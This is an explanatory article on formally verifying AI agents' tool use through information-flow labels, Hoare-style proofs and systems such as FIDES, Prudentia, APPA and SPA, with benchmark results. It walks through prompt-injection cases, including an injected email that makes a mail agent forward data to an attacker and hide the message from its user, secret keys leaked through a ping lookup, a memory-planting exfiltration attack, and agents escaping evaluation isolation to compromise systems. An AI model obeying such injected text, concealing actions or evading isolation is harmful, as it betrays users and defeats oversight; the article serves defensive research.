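# Formal verification of AI agent behaviour through typed data flows and proof obligations

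## What does it mean to verify what an AI agent does?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system satisfies a precisely stated property. Engineers have long applied it to compilers, operating-system kernels and processor designs. Researchers are now trying to apply it to AI agents, which are language models that act on computer systems by calling tools. These tools send messages, move money, change files or drive machines, and some of their effects cannot be undone.

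An agent runs in a loop. The user states a task in ordinary language. The model reads the task and descriptions of the available tools, then emits a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. Software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the task ends. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. That request leads to an email search, some retrievals and a write to local storage. A tool that changes something outside the agent, such as the one that writes the file, is called an actuator. The agent's trace is the ordered record of its calls and their results.

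### The mailbox example

*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) describes an email assistant with two tools, one that fetches mail and one that sends it. Its user, Michelle, asks, "Can you fetch and summarize my emails?" The assistant fetches her inbox, which contains mostly ordinary business mail but also a message from an attacker. Posing as a compliance notice, the message claims that all mailbox contents need an external backup and tells the assistant to send a summary to an outside address next. It also tells the assistant not to ask Michelle for confirmation or mention the email or the forwarding.

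The agent complies and calls the sending tool with the attacker's address and a summary of the four business messages. It then shows Michelle a summary of her mail that leaves out the hostile message. Both tools worked as designed, but by the time she reads the summary, the attacker has the details of her deals and nothing on her screen indicates that anything went wrong.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in the data that an agent reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. This works because the user's request and the attacker's text reach the model in a single stream of tokens, and no model reliably keeps the two apart. Meijer compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and a badly built database executes it.

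Real agents have failed in the same way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, analyses eleven attacks. In one, a hidden instruction in a code file told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from a configuration file and pass them to `ping`, a command that tests whether another machine is reachable. `ping` first looks up the machine's address, and the secret left the computer inside that look-up. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running `ping`.

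An agent sometimes needs to follow instructions it finds in data, so making the model ignore all of them would not solve the problem. It has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. An agent summarising one issue in a software project may rightly decide, after reading it, to summarise a second issue that the first depends on. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish wanted from unwanted changes of plan by where the new text came from and how far it alters the task.

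### Why passing tests does not settle the matter

If Michelle's assistant resists a thousand hostile emails in testing, its developer still doesn't know whether the next one will succeed. In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra gives the example of his university's computer, which multiplied 27-bit numbers. Trying each of the 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications once, at 2¹⁴ a second, would take about 30,000 years. He concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. There are even more possible emails, since a string of only twelve lower-case letters has more than 2⁵⁴ variants. Models also sample their output at random, so an email that fails once may succeed when sent again. Meijer likens evaluations of models to "flaky tests", which pass on one run and fail on another with nothing changed.

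The gap matters more when there is an adversary, because attackers do not choose their inputs at random. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a filter that correctly denies 99% of unauthorised requests leaves 1% for an attacker to look for. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) argued that if a hired team of attackers fails to break into a system, we can conclude only that its security is unknown.

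Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. Suppose a few lines of code between Michelle's assistant and the mail server check each recipient against a list of permitted addresses before sending anything. The code has one branch that sends the message and one that refuses, and the sending branch runs only if the recipient is on the list. This argument covers every email anyone could write, because the email's contents play no part in it. It does depend on the code being the only route to the mail server, and on the list being right.

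### Specifications and proof obligations

A proof needs a formal statement of what the agent must or must not do, its specification. *Soteria* (2026), a system for checking agents' plans, writes a trace as a list of triples (aᵢ, xᵢ, rᵢ), where aᵢ is the tool in the i-th call, xᵢ its arguments and rᵢ its result. A specification is then a logical formula about traces. For Michelle's assistant one might write:

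for every i, if aᵢ = send_email, then the recipient in xᵢ is a permitted address.

Each tool also has a contract, which consists of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition that relates inputs to outputs. An execution conforms if its trace satisfies every specification and every call meets its tool's precondition.

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as "No summary goes to an outsider." A liveness property states that something must happen, such as "Michelle eventually gets her summary." An agent that does nothing satisfies the first example but not the second, so a proof of safety alone is no evidence that an agent is useful. The two kinds also call for different techniques. Software can enforce the rule about outsiders by refusing any call that would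 break it, but refusing calls cannot make a model finish a task well. Writers on agents sometimes use the terms more loosely. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety property as any formula of certain temporal logics, which can also express requirements that Lamport would call liveness.

The standard way to get from a program and a specification to something a machine can check comes from Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). He introduced a notation, now usually written {P} Q {R}, with this meaning: if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. Take an agent with a spending limit of 100, and one step of its program that records a payment:

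{spent ≤ 60 and amount ≤ 40}  spent := spent + amount  {spent ≤ 100}

Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards. Whatever should hold of the variable afterwards must hold of the assigned expression beforehand, so one substitutes "spent + amount" for "spent" in the postcondition and gets spent + amount ≤ 100. The triple is therefore correct if the stated precondition implies that inequality. This implication is the proof obligation, also called a verification condition:

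for all integers spent and amount, if spent ≤ 60 and amount ≤ 40, then spent + amount ≤ 100.

An automatic solver such as Z3 checks the obligation by looking for a counterexample. It searches for integers that satisfy both assumptions and the negated conclusion, spent + amount > 100. Adding the assumptions gives spent + amount ≤ 100, a contradiction, so no such integers exist and the obligation is valid. Had the programmer written amount ≤ 50, the solver could have returned spent = 60 and amount = 50, an overspend of 10. Other rules combine triples to cover longer programs. If the postcondition of one step is the precondition of the next, the two steps have a joint triple. Hoare's own example, a short routine that divides by repeated subtraction, needed twelve lines of proof, which he called "excessively tedious", but solvers now automate much of that work.

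His triples guarantee that the result is right if the program finishes, but not that it finishes. They also depend on assumptions about the machine. The payment example is valid for mathematical integers, but it is false on a computer whose 32-bit numbers wrap around when they overflow, because two very negative values can add up to a large positive one. A programmer would want to rule out negative payments anyway, which the triple above does not do. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the proof itself does not check. Here it includes the solver, the arithmetic, and the assumption that the payment tool moves the recorded amount. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a guarded agent's trusted base includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy, and the program that enforces it. Even if the policy is enforced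 perfectly, it may not capture what the user wanted.

Type checking is a lighter form of verification than proof. A type specifies what kind of value an expression in a program may hold and which operations will accept it. A type checker reads the program before it runs and rejects it if it breaks these rules. If the sending tool accepts only values of type "address the user approved", the checker rejects a program that passes it an address copied from an email. Programmers accept types more readily than proofs because the checking is automatic and quick, though simple types express much less than a full specification can.

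### Four things one might try to prove safe

The most ambitious claim in Michelle's case is that the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, ensure that it never obeys an instruction hidden in an email. Proofs about neural networks exist. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) has a language model write the weights of a separate network that chooses actions, and then applies probabilistic model checking, which computes how likely a mathematically described system is to reach given states. If the check fails, the language model uses its output to help repair the weights. This method needs a formal model of the setting in which the network acts and a formal property to check, but nobody has a formal definition of "an instruction the model should have ignored" that covers all text. Christodorescu and colleagues state that one cannot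 prove a language model will always enforce a policy. They point to its random output, its opacity and its continuous internal representations, which let attackers search efficiently for harmful inputs that look harmless.

A second possible target is the plan or program that the model writes before anything runs. Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions π = (a₁, …, aₙ), and verification as deciding whether π satisfies a property φ. For example, a plan that fetches Michelle's mail, summarises it and returns the summary contains no sending step. A checker can establish this by reading the plan, because the plan is a short text in a language with fixed rules, however the model arrived at it.

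One can also try to prove that the software carrying the model's calls to the actuators blocks every message to an outsider, whatever calls the model emits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) covers skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that agents load for particular jobs. It treats the model as a random process that emits tool calls and does not represent anything inside it. Its argument needs only one fact about the model's side, which is that the surrounding software can intercept every tool call before it reaches the host system.

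The most far-reaching claims about an agent's behaviour concern its effects in the world. *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads* (Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, 2024) gives the example of an agent that carries out environmental projects to earn biodiversity credits. The agent might falsify the sensor data on habitat loss, which denying it write access to those files would prevent. It might leak the locations of rare animals to poachers, and preventing that requires controlling where data flows. It might also carry out a project that breaches water-rights agreements. Ruling that out, even with high probability, requires a world model, a formal description of how rivers, farms and institutions respond to the agent's actions.

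Most current work on verifying agents addresses their plans and the software around the model. Both are discrete objects with defined behaviour, so the methods of program verification apply to them. A guarantee about the software also still holds if the model is replaced, and it holds whether a forbidden call comes from an injected email, a mistake or a goal of the model's own. Because the model may have such a goal, the enforcement software has to withstand attacks by the model itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and were able to compromise systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

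Such proofs cover an agent's calls but not the meaning of its text. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) monitors only the trace of messages, calls and results, and says its method cannot check rules that judge the meaning of free text. A rule about recipients, for example, would not catch a false summary sent to the right person. Verification of whole tasks is less developed still. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and found no system with formally grounded guarantees at that level.

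### Where the methods come from

Almost all of these ideas began outside AI. Leroy (2021), in the lecture *How can we reason about software?*, traces program proof to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Hoare in 1969. Anderson's 1972 report set out the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access a program makes against a list of what its user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing, a standard that a commercial operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions failed. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), gave each piece of data a security class and defined which classes may flow into which. A result computed from medical and financial records, for example, could go only where both kinds of record may go. In the 1990s came the idea of making an untrusted party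 supply the proof. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had an operating-system kernel publish a safety policy and accept untrusted programs that came with a formal proof of compliance. Checking such a proof is quick, even though finding it can be hard. Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that the recipient need trust only the simple checker and the soundness of its own policy, because tampering with the program either invalidates the proof or leaves the program safe.

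With agents, the hard part of applying this inherited approach is writing the policy. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions once, but an agent gets a new purpose with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the instruction "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", which justifies opening one page and writing in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change, and by then the agent may already have read text written by strangers.

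## How can labels on data decide which actions an agent may take?

Information-flow control attaches rules to data instead of to tasks. Each piece of data carries a label that records who may read it and how far its source is trusted. The label follows the data as the agent uses it, and each tool has a policy listing the labels it accepts. A policy such as "make no payment based on text from an untrusted source" can stay the same whatever the user asks for.

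*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent that Microsoft researchers built on this principle. Later designs either extend FIDES or are compared with it.

### Labels and how they combine

A FIDES label has two parts. The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality part can be as simple as public or secret, but a set of permitted readers is more useful.

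The possible labels form a lattice, which is an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound. This bound is their join, written ⊔. Labels higher in the order are more restrictive, so T lies below U, and T ⊔ U = U. A smaller set of readers is also more restrictive, so the join of two reader sets is their intersection. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. A text computed from both has the reader set

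{Ann, Ben, Carla} ⊔ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

Ann may not read the text because it might reveal something from the second document, and Dev may not because it might reveal something from the first. Joining full labels means joining each part separately. If the first document is trusted and the second is not, the result is (U, {Ben, Carla}).

In taint tracking, a result inherits the join of the labels of everything it was computed from. One can trace which variables feed into which others in an ordinary program, but a language model mixes everything in its context, so FIDES gives the model's output the join of the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions it received. This is safe but coarse, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating the flows inside a model as an open research challenge. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, by Siddiqui and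 others, which finds the subset of messages that influence a response and regenerates the response from those alone, so that the new response needs only the labels of that subset.

### The labelled loop

The system prompt and the user's request enter the loop with the label (T, everyone), unless the developer chooses another. FIDES stores the conversation history with the join of its labels. When it sends the history to the model, it gives the reply the same label.

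If the reply is a tool call, a policy engine checks the labels on the choice of tool and on each argument, and the tool runs only if the call passes. The model takes no part in this check, so no text it reads can override a refusal. The tool's result receives the join of the call's labels and the labels of any stored data that the tool read. In practice, a wrapper around each tool writes these labels into a metadata field, which can cover a whole result or a single item, such as the subject line of one email. The result is added to the history, the history's label is raised if necessary, and the loop repeats.

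Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data out may run only if everyone who would receive the data belongs to its reader set.

Michelle's inbox, from Meijer's example, shows both at work. It contains four business messages and the attacker's fake compliance notice. Suppose the wrapper marks every message as untrusted and takes its sender and recipients as its readers. Michelle's request has the label (T, everyone), so the call that fetches her mail passes. The messages arrive with these labels:

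business message i: (U, {Michelle, senderᵢ}), for i = 1 to 4

attacker's message: (U, {Michelle, attacker})

If the senders are all different people, Michelle is the only person in all five reader sets, and the history's label becomes (U, {Michelle}). The model reads the notice, follows its instructions and proposes to send a summary to the attacker's address. The tool choice, the address and the summary all came from this history, so all three carry its label. The call fails the first policy because it is untrusted and the second because the attacker is not in {Michelle}, so it never reaches the mail server.

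Each policy leaves a gap if used alone. Under the first, the agent could send confidential data to someone outside the reader set, but only based on trusted text, so the user presumably intended it. Security researchers call this robust declassification. An attacker could still steer the agent if only the second policy applied, although the agent could send data only to people already allowed to read it. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues let an email go out if it satisfied either policy.

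Neither policy protects the summary that Michelle reads. FIDES treats replies to the user as inconsequential, so a hijacked model could still leave the hostile message out of the summary. The reply carries the label "untrusted", which an interface could display.

All of this depends on the initial labels being correct. For example, a label based on an email's headers would list the original recipients but miss anyone it was later forwarded to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore counts the labels and the software that propagates them as part of the trusted base.

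### Why labels spread

Now suppose Michelle asks the agent to summarise her mail and send the summary to her manager. After the fetch, the history has the same label as before, (U, {Michelle}), so the policy engine also refuses the call to send the summary. It compares labels and has no information about what Michelle wanted.

Once the history's label blocks an action, nothing the agent reads afterwards can unblock it. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove this in *APPA* from the properties of the join. Each new piece of data either leaves the label unchanged or makes it more restrictive, so a recipient missing from the reader set stays missing, and untrusted history stays untrusted. With n possible readers and two levels of trust, the label can become more restrictive at most n + 1 times. In the worst case, the history ends up untrusted and nobody may receive it. An agent working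 through a mailbox can get close to that point within a few messages.

### Keeping data out of the history

FIDES limits the spread of labels by hiding data from the model that plans the calls. Before it adds a tool result to the history, it compares each item's label with the history's. If an item would raise the history's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES substitutes the stored value, with its label, before the policy check.

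This is enough to handle a request to read the top three emails and forward them to a colleague on Slack. The model calls the mail tool, receives the name of a variable holding the emails and passes that name to the messaging tool. The emails never enter the model's context, so its choice of tool and recipient stays trusted even though the forwarded text is untrusted. A policy can then require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body.

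Summarising the three emails before sending them is harder, because a model has to read them. FIDES uses the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A second, quarantined model with no tools reads the hidden emails, and its summary goes into a new variable. A hostile email can make this model write a false or empty summary but cannot influence which call comes next.

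Other requests require the planning model itself to use some of the information. Costa and colleagues give the example of checking three emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event if there is one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a given type, which it adds to the label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. In the example, the agent first asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and the planning model reads the yes-or-no answer. If it is yes, the agent asks for the event details, stores them in a variable and passes the variable to the calendar tool.

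The yes-or-no answer is still untrusted, but a policy may accept it because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. This is endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat less trusted data as trusted. The attacker still controls the bit and can decide whether the event appears in the calendar. The ranking of labels also doesn't count answers. The join of two yes-or-no labels is another yes-or-no label, even though two answers carry two bits, so a plan that asks many questions lets in more untrusted information than its label indicates.

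The calendar request is what Costa and colleagues call a data-dependent task. Let D be the set of possible contents of the mailbox and other stores, and let S(d) be the set of sequences of tool calls, each ending in a final response, that solve the task when the contents are d. The task is data-independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

which means that one fixed sequence works whatever the emails contain. Forwarding and summarising meet this condition, because the sequence can refer to the emails by variable name. The calendar request does not, since the right sequence includes the calendar call for some mailboxes and omits it for others. An agent can keep untrusted data away from its planning model completely only when the task is data-independent.

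### What the 2025 experiments found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a 2024 prompt injection benchmark by Debenedetti and others. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace, with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, each representing an attacker's goal. Each test plants an injection in data that the agent will read during a user task, then checks whether the user's goal and the attacker's goal were met. Costa and colleagues chose an attack in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has and spells out the calls the agent should make.

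With GPT-4o as the model and no defence, 152 injections succeeded. The best probabilistic defence, in which the model starts by discarding every tool the task does not seem to need, let 20 through. FIDES with its policies switched off let 21 through, because the model could still open variables and carry on. With the policies on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, all on Slack, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was real. Across all the agents they tested, such miscounts were mostly calls the engine had blocked, actions the policies allowed, or changes to the wording of a reply, such as praise for a particular hotel.

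Agents completed fewer tasks with the security measures in place. The table gives the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Model and agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, labels and policies only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
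| o1, no protection | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, labels and policies only | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES with policies | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

The fall from 93.3% to 20% on Slack shows how much the spread of labels can reduce task completion. Hiding data recovered part of the loss. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES's completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the agent with only labels and policies when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points higher when both used o1, a reasoning model that handled variables better. Even so, FIDES with o1 completed about 61% of tasks on average, against 84% for the unprotected agent.

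The kind of task accounts for much of that gap. Only 5% of workspace tasks are data-dependent, compared with 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid when the file is untrusted. The tested version of FIDES did not include the restricted answer types, which the researchers thought unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

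Two choices in the set-up favoured the defence. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targets it, but nobody running a real agent has a list of the fields that attackers will target. For payments, they checked only whether the decision to pay came from a trusted context and ignored the labels on the arguments. Under that relaxed policy, an account number that an attacker wrote into an invoice could reach the payment tool inside a variable.

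AgentDojo's fixed attacks have since become much less effective. Kravchenko and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna without any defence through 160 workspace episodes, and it followed none of the injections, whereas GPT-4o complied with 31%. An attack success rate of zero on this benchmark therefore no longer distinguishes a good defence from none. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and others in which attackers who adapted to the defence beat a combination of two model-training defences every time, and twelve other probabilistic defences with similar ease, so resisting fixed attacks does not show that models can now protect themselves.

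### Planning for fewer approvals

When a call fails a policy, the agent can ask its user to approve it instead of abandoning the task. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations overlooked this option. Those evaluations scored protected agents as if no user could approve a call, and compared them with unprotected agents that acted as if a user had approved every call. Products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before most calls that change something. Labels can reduce the number of these requests, since a call that satisfies the policies needs no approval on security grounds.

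The researchers therefore measure how many approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes, and what share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each. They also built Prudentia, which keeps the FIDES checks but gives the model information about them. Tool descriptions state each tool's policy, the model receives the label of its history, and it must write a justification and its next calls before it opens a variable.

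When Prudentia opens untrusted content, such as an email, it can also ask the user to endorse it. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential call. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, the history becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. Endorsing the email replaces those ten approvals with one. Prudentia has no similar shortcut for releasing confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the particular call.

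The results on AgentDojo depended on the model:

| Agent | Approvals needed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed without approval, GPT-4o | Approvals needed, GPT-5 | Tasks completed without approval, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 59.4 | 28.0% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Labels and policies only | 39.4 | 38.4% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 7.8 | 50.3% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 23.8 | 42.5% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

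With GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth of the approvals that FIDES did and completed about as many tasks overall. With GPT-4o it needed three times as many, so the extra information helps only a model that can plan with it. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment and vote on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded with any of the four models tested. Attacks diverted unprotected agents in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. All the WASP user tasks are data-independent, which makes them easy cases for this method.

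The planning also uses more computation. With GPT-4o, the average banking task cost 0.4 cents with only labels and policies, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia, although the researchers had not tried to reduce the cost.

These counts assume that the user approves every call a legitimate task needs and stops every injected one. A user's mistake does more harm with endorsement than with approval of a single call. Wrongly approving a call allows only that call, but wrongly endorsing an email turns the attacker's text into trusted data, and the integrity check will then pass every later call that results from that text.

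### Recovering from a refusal, and tools without labels

Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA so that when it blocks a call, it gives the agent a list of ways forward. Reading more data cannot clear a failed trust or reader check, so the list contains other steps. The agent may be able to complete a missing prerequisite, such as logging a legal clearance before it sends contract terms. It can run a registered program that strips personal details from the data. It can also ask an authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, to allow the exact call it has proposed. Unlike an endorsement, this ruling has no lasting effect, because it changes no labels and expires with the call. APPA searches a finite set of registered steps for a way forward, and Kravchenko and colleagues prove that it finds one whenever the set contains one.

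APPA can also stop labels from spreading by opening a separate branch of the conversation. The branch starts with a copy of the history and its label, reads the untrusted page, and returns an answer in a format fixed beforehand in the main conversation. The format can include yes-or-no values, bounded numbers and choices from a list, but not free text. The agent then discards the branch and everything read in it. The branch has to inherit the label, or the agent could use it to remove the label from confidential data already in the history. As with the restricted types in FIDES, a hijacked branch can still return a false value that fits the format, so the developer has to decide whether to treat the answer as trusted.

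FIDES and APPA also check labels at different times. Suppose a single tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. The FIDES loop checks the labels on the call and its arguments before the tool runs, but it adds the labels of the data the tool reads only to the result, after the email has been sent. APPA works out which label the call would produce and checks the recipient against that label before the tool runs. When the tool returns, APPA checks the actual result before it reaches the model.

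Few real tools come with labels. APPA marks the output of an unlabelled tool as unknown and lets the agent keep using it. APPA calls a registered classifier to supply the missing label only when a later check needs it, and a limit set in advance restricts how permissive that label can be. If no classifier applies, the check fails. A company can therefore start with a few labelled tools and add more over time. The method is as strict as full labelling only if the classifier never assigns a label more permissive than the true one.

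Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected episodes. APPA completed 64% to 77% of tasks on AgentThreatBench, a public suite of 24 tasks on poisoned memory, hijacked goals and data theft. It completed 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks that the researchers wrote. They also removed parts of the system and tested it on Bench-Corp with GPT-5.6 Luna. The full version of APPA completed 88% of tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35% without the list of remedies. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. Most of the completed tasks therefore depended on the recovery steps, and the checks stopped the attacks without them.

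Two versions of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks, and 26% to 35% of the attacks on them succeeded. These results are weak evidence about the FIDES design, because the researchers built Bench-Corp around APPA's own mechanisms. The policies they wrote for FIDES also omitted several of the rules that the tasks test, such as sending a message exactly once.

### Agents that remember

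Many agents keep information from one request to the next, so an attack can begin in one request and take effect in a later one. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker wrote the invoice, it may contain a hidden instruction that takes effect when the agent plans Tuesday's payment. Or it may contain no instruction, only the attacker's account number, which the agent then pays while following a sensible plan. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real attack through the long-term memory of the ChatGPT app for macOS. A hostile document or website planted instructions in that memory, and from then on the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the address of an invisible image.

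SPA has the model write a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. Software then carries the labels through the plan and rejects it if any step would break a policy. The check covers every argument of every call, so an untrusted account number cannot reach a payment tool that requires trusted input. A step that runs only when a condition holds also inherits the label of the data in that condition. This addresses some of the leaks through control flow that FIDES does not track. The model does not get a second try after a rejection, because it could otherwise keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed.

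Once a plan has run, SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description. In later planning, the model receives only the description, which consists of the data's format and the model's own notes on what the result is and why it was needed. The model wrote those notes before it received any tool output, so they contain none of the attacker's text. If Tuesday's plan retrieves the invoice, the value still has Monday's label, so the account number remains untrusted.

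To test this, Girrens and Wang turned the 97 AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests, with the injections in place from the start. They ran the resulting benchmark, AgentDojo-MQ, with GPT-5.4 nano. When an earlier request had stored the needed result, later plans retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and in 89.9% with them, so hiding the stored values reduced their reuse only slightly.

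The experiments provide less evidence about security. On the original single-request tasks, planning in advance had already reduced successful attacks to 0.4% of 949 runs, and the label checks removed the last four. On AgentDojo-MQ, the rate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the remaining successes included two runs in which SPA had rejected the plan. Even when the planning model could see the stored values and there were no label checks, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these injections are a weak test of delayed attacks because few of them affect a later request.

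The drop in completed tasks was much clearer. Without any attack, label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on AgentDojo-MQ. On the original tasks, the checker rejected about 53% of plans, usually because a plan passed one tool's output to another tool that required more trusted input. Paying an honest supplier's invoice involves the same flow as paying a forged one, so the labels can't be used to distinguish them. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields, setting a separate trust requirement for each argument, and endorsing a value only after an explicit check, such as comparing the account number with one the user has already confirmed.

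## How can information leak past the labels, and can a proof rule that out?

Taint tracking follows data that an agent copies or computes with. A program can also reveal a secret without copying it, by acting differently depending on the secret's value. Denning called leaks through copying or computation explicit flows, and leaks through this kind of branching implicit flows. Her example of an implicit flow is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b starts at some other number, anyone who reads b at the end learns whether a was 0, even if the assignment never ran.

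Agents leak in the same way. Suppose an agent reads a confidential ledger and sends an outside supplier a standard notice only if the account is overdrawn. The notice contains nothing from the ledger, but its arrival reveals that the account is overdrawn. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls a tool result's influence on a later call implicit if no part of the result is in the call's arguments, but the agent would not have made the call if the result had been replaced with neutral text. Label tracking has trouble with such cases because it observes one run, and the definition depends on what the agent would have done in another.

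### Leaks through skipped branches

In the 1970s Fenton proposed labelling the program's current position as well as its data. When the program enters a branch that depends on a secret, this label, usually written pc for "program counter", becomes secret. It returns to its previous level when the program leaves the branch. Anything the program writes inside the branch counts as secret, whatever its value.

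That isn't enough if the labels on variables can change during a run. Russo and Sabelfeld show why with a short program in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*. The variable "secret" is either 0 or 1.

```
public := 1; temp := 0
if secret then temp := 1
if temp ≠ 1 then public := 0
```

A monitor that raises a variable's label whenever an assignment runs inside a secret branch can still miss a leak. For example, a program might start with temp at 0 and "public" at 1, both labelled public. Its first branch sets temp to 1 if the secret is 1, and its second branch sets "public" to 0 if temp is 0. When the secret is 1, temp becomes 1 and is labelled secret. The program then skips the second branch, so "public" keeps its value of 1 and its public label. When the secret is 0, temp keeps its value of 0 and its public label, so the second branch runs and sets "public" to 0. The monitor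 doesn't raise the label on "public" because temp, which the branch condition depends on, is labelled public. In both runs, "public" ends up equal to the secret and still carries a public label.

*Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) discusses a remedy called the no-sensitive-upgrade check, which halts a program when code in a branch that depends on a secret tries to write to a public variable. In this example, it halts the run at "temp := 1" if the secret is 1. The run with a secret of 0 still finishes, so anyone who can tell whether the program finished still learns the secret. The check also halts some harmless programs. Russo and Sabelfeld proved that any monitor that catches every leak while examining only the instructions a run executes must halt or alter some programs that a type checker can correctly approve by reading the whole text beforehand.

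### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

A program satisfies noninterference if changing its secret inputs changes nothing a public observer can see. The definition compares two runs, so no single run can show a violation. Noninterference is therefore not a safety property in Lamport's sense, and a monitor that watches one run can enforce it only by forbidding more than necessary.

FIDES has a weaker guarantee, explicit secrecy, which considers one path through the program at a time. Let the function g describe what a particular sequence of steps does to the stored data, and write d₁ =ₗ d₂ if two data stores agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every sequence of steps the agent can take from a store d₁,

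if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

Because g is fixed, the definition doesn't cover why the agent took this path instead of another. The overdraft notice satisfies the definition, since the path that sends it uses the same text whatever the ledger contains. But the notice violates noninterference, because with a different ledger the agent would have sent nothing.

Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because, they argue, noninterference would essentially forbid any call that may write public data after a call that may read secret data. For example, an agent that had read a confidential calendar could no longer run a public web search. Browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system for Android phones, make the same compromise.

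*GIF* (2026) also considers noninterference too strong, because in a language model any token in the context may weakly affect any later token. An analysis that forbids all flow therefore either marks nearly everything as tainted or takes too much computation. *GIF* instead measures the flow by slightly changing the numerical representation of a stretch of input and checking how far the model's output probabilities shift. A policy intervenes only when the shift is large. This permits more calls, but someone then has to decide how much leakage is acceptable.

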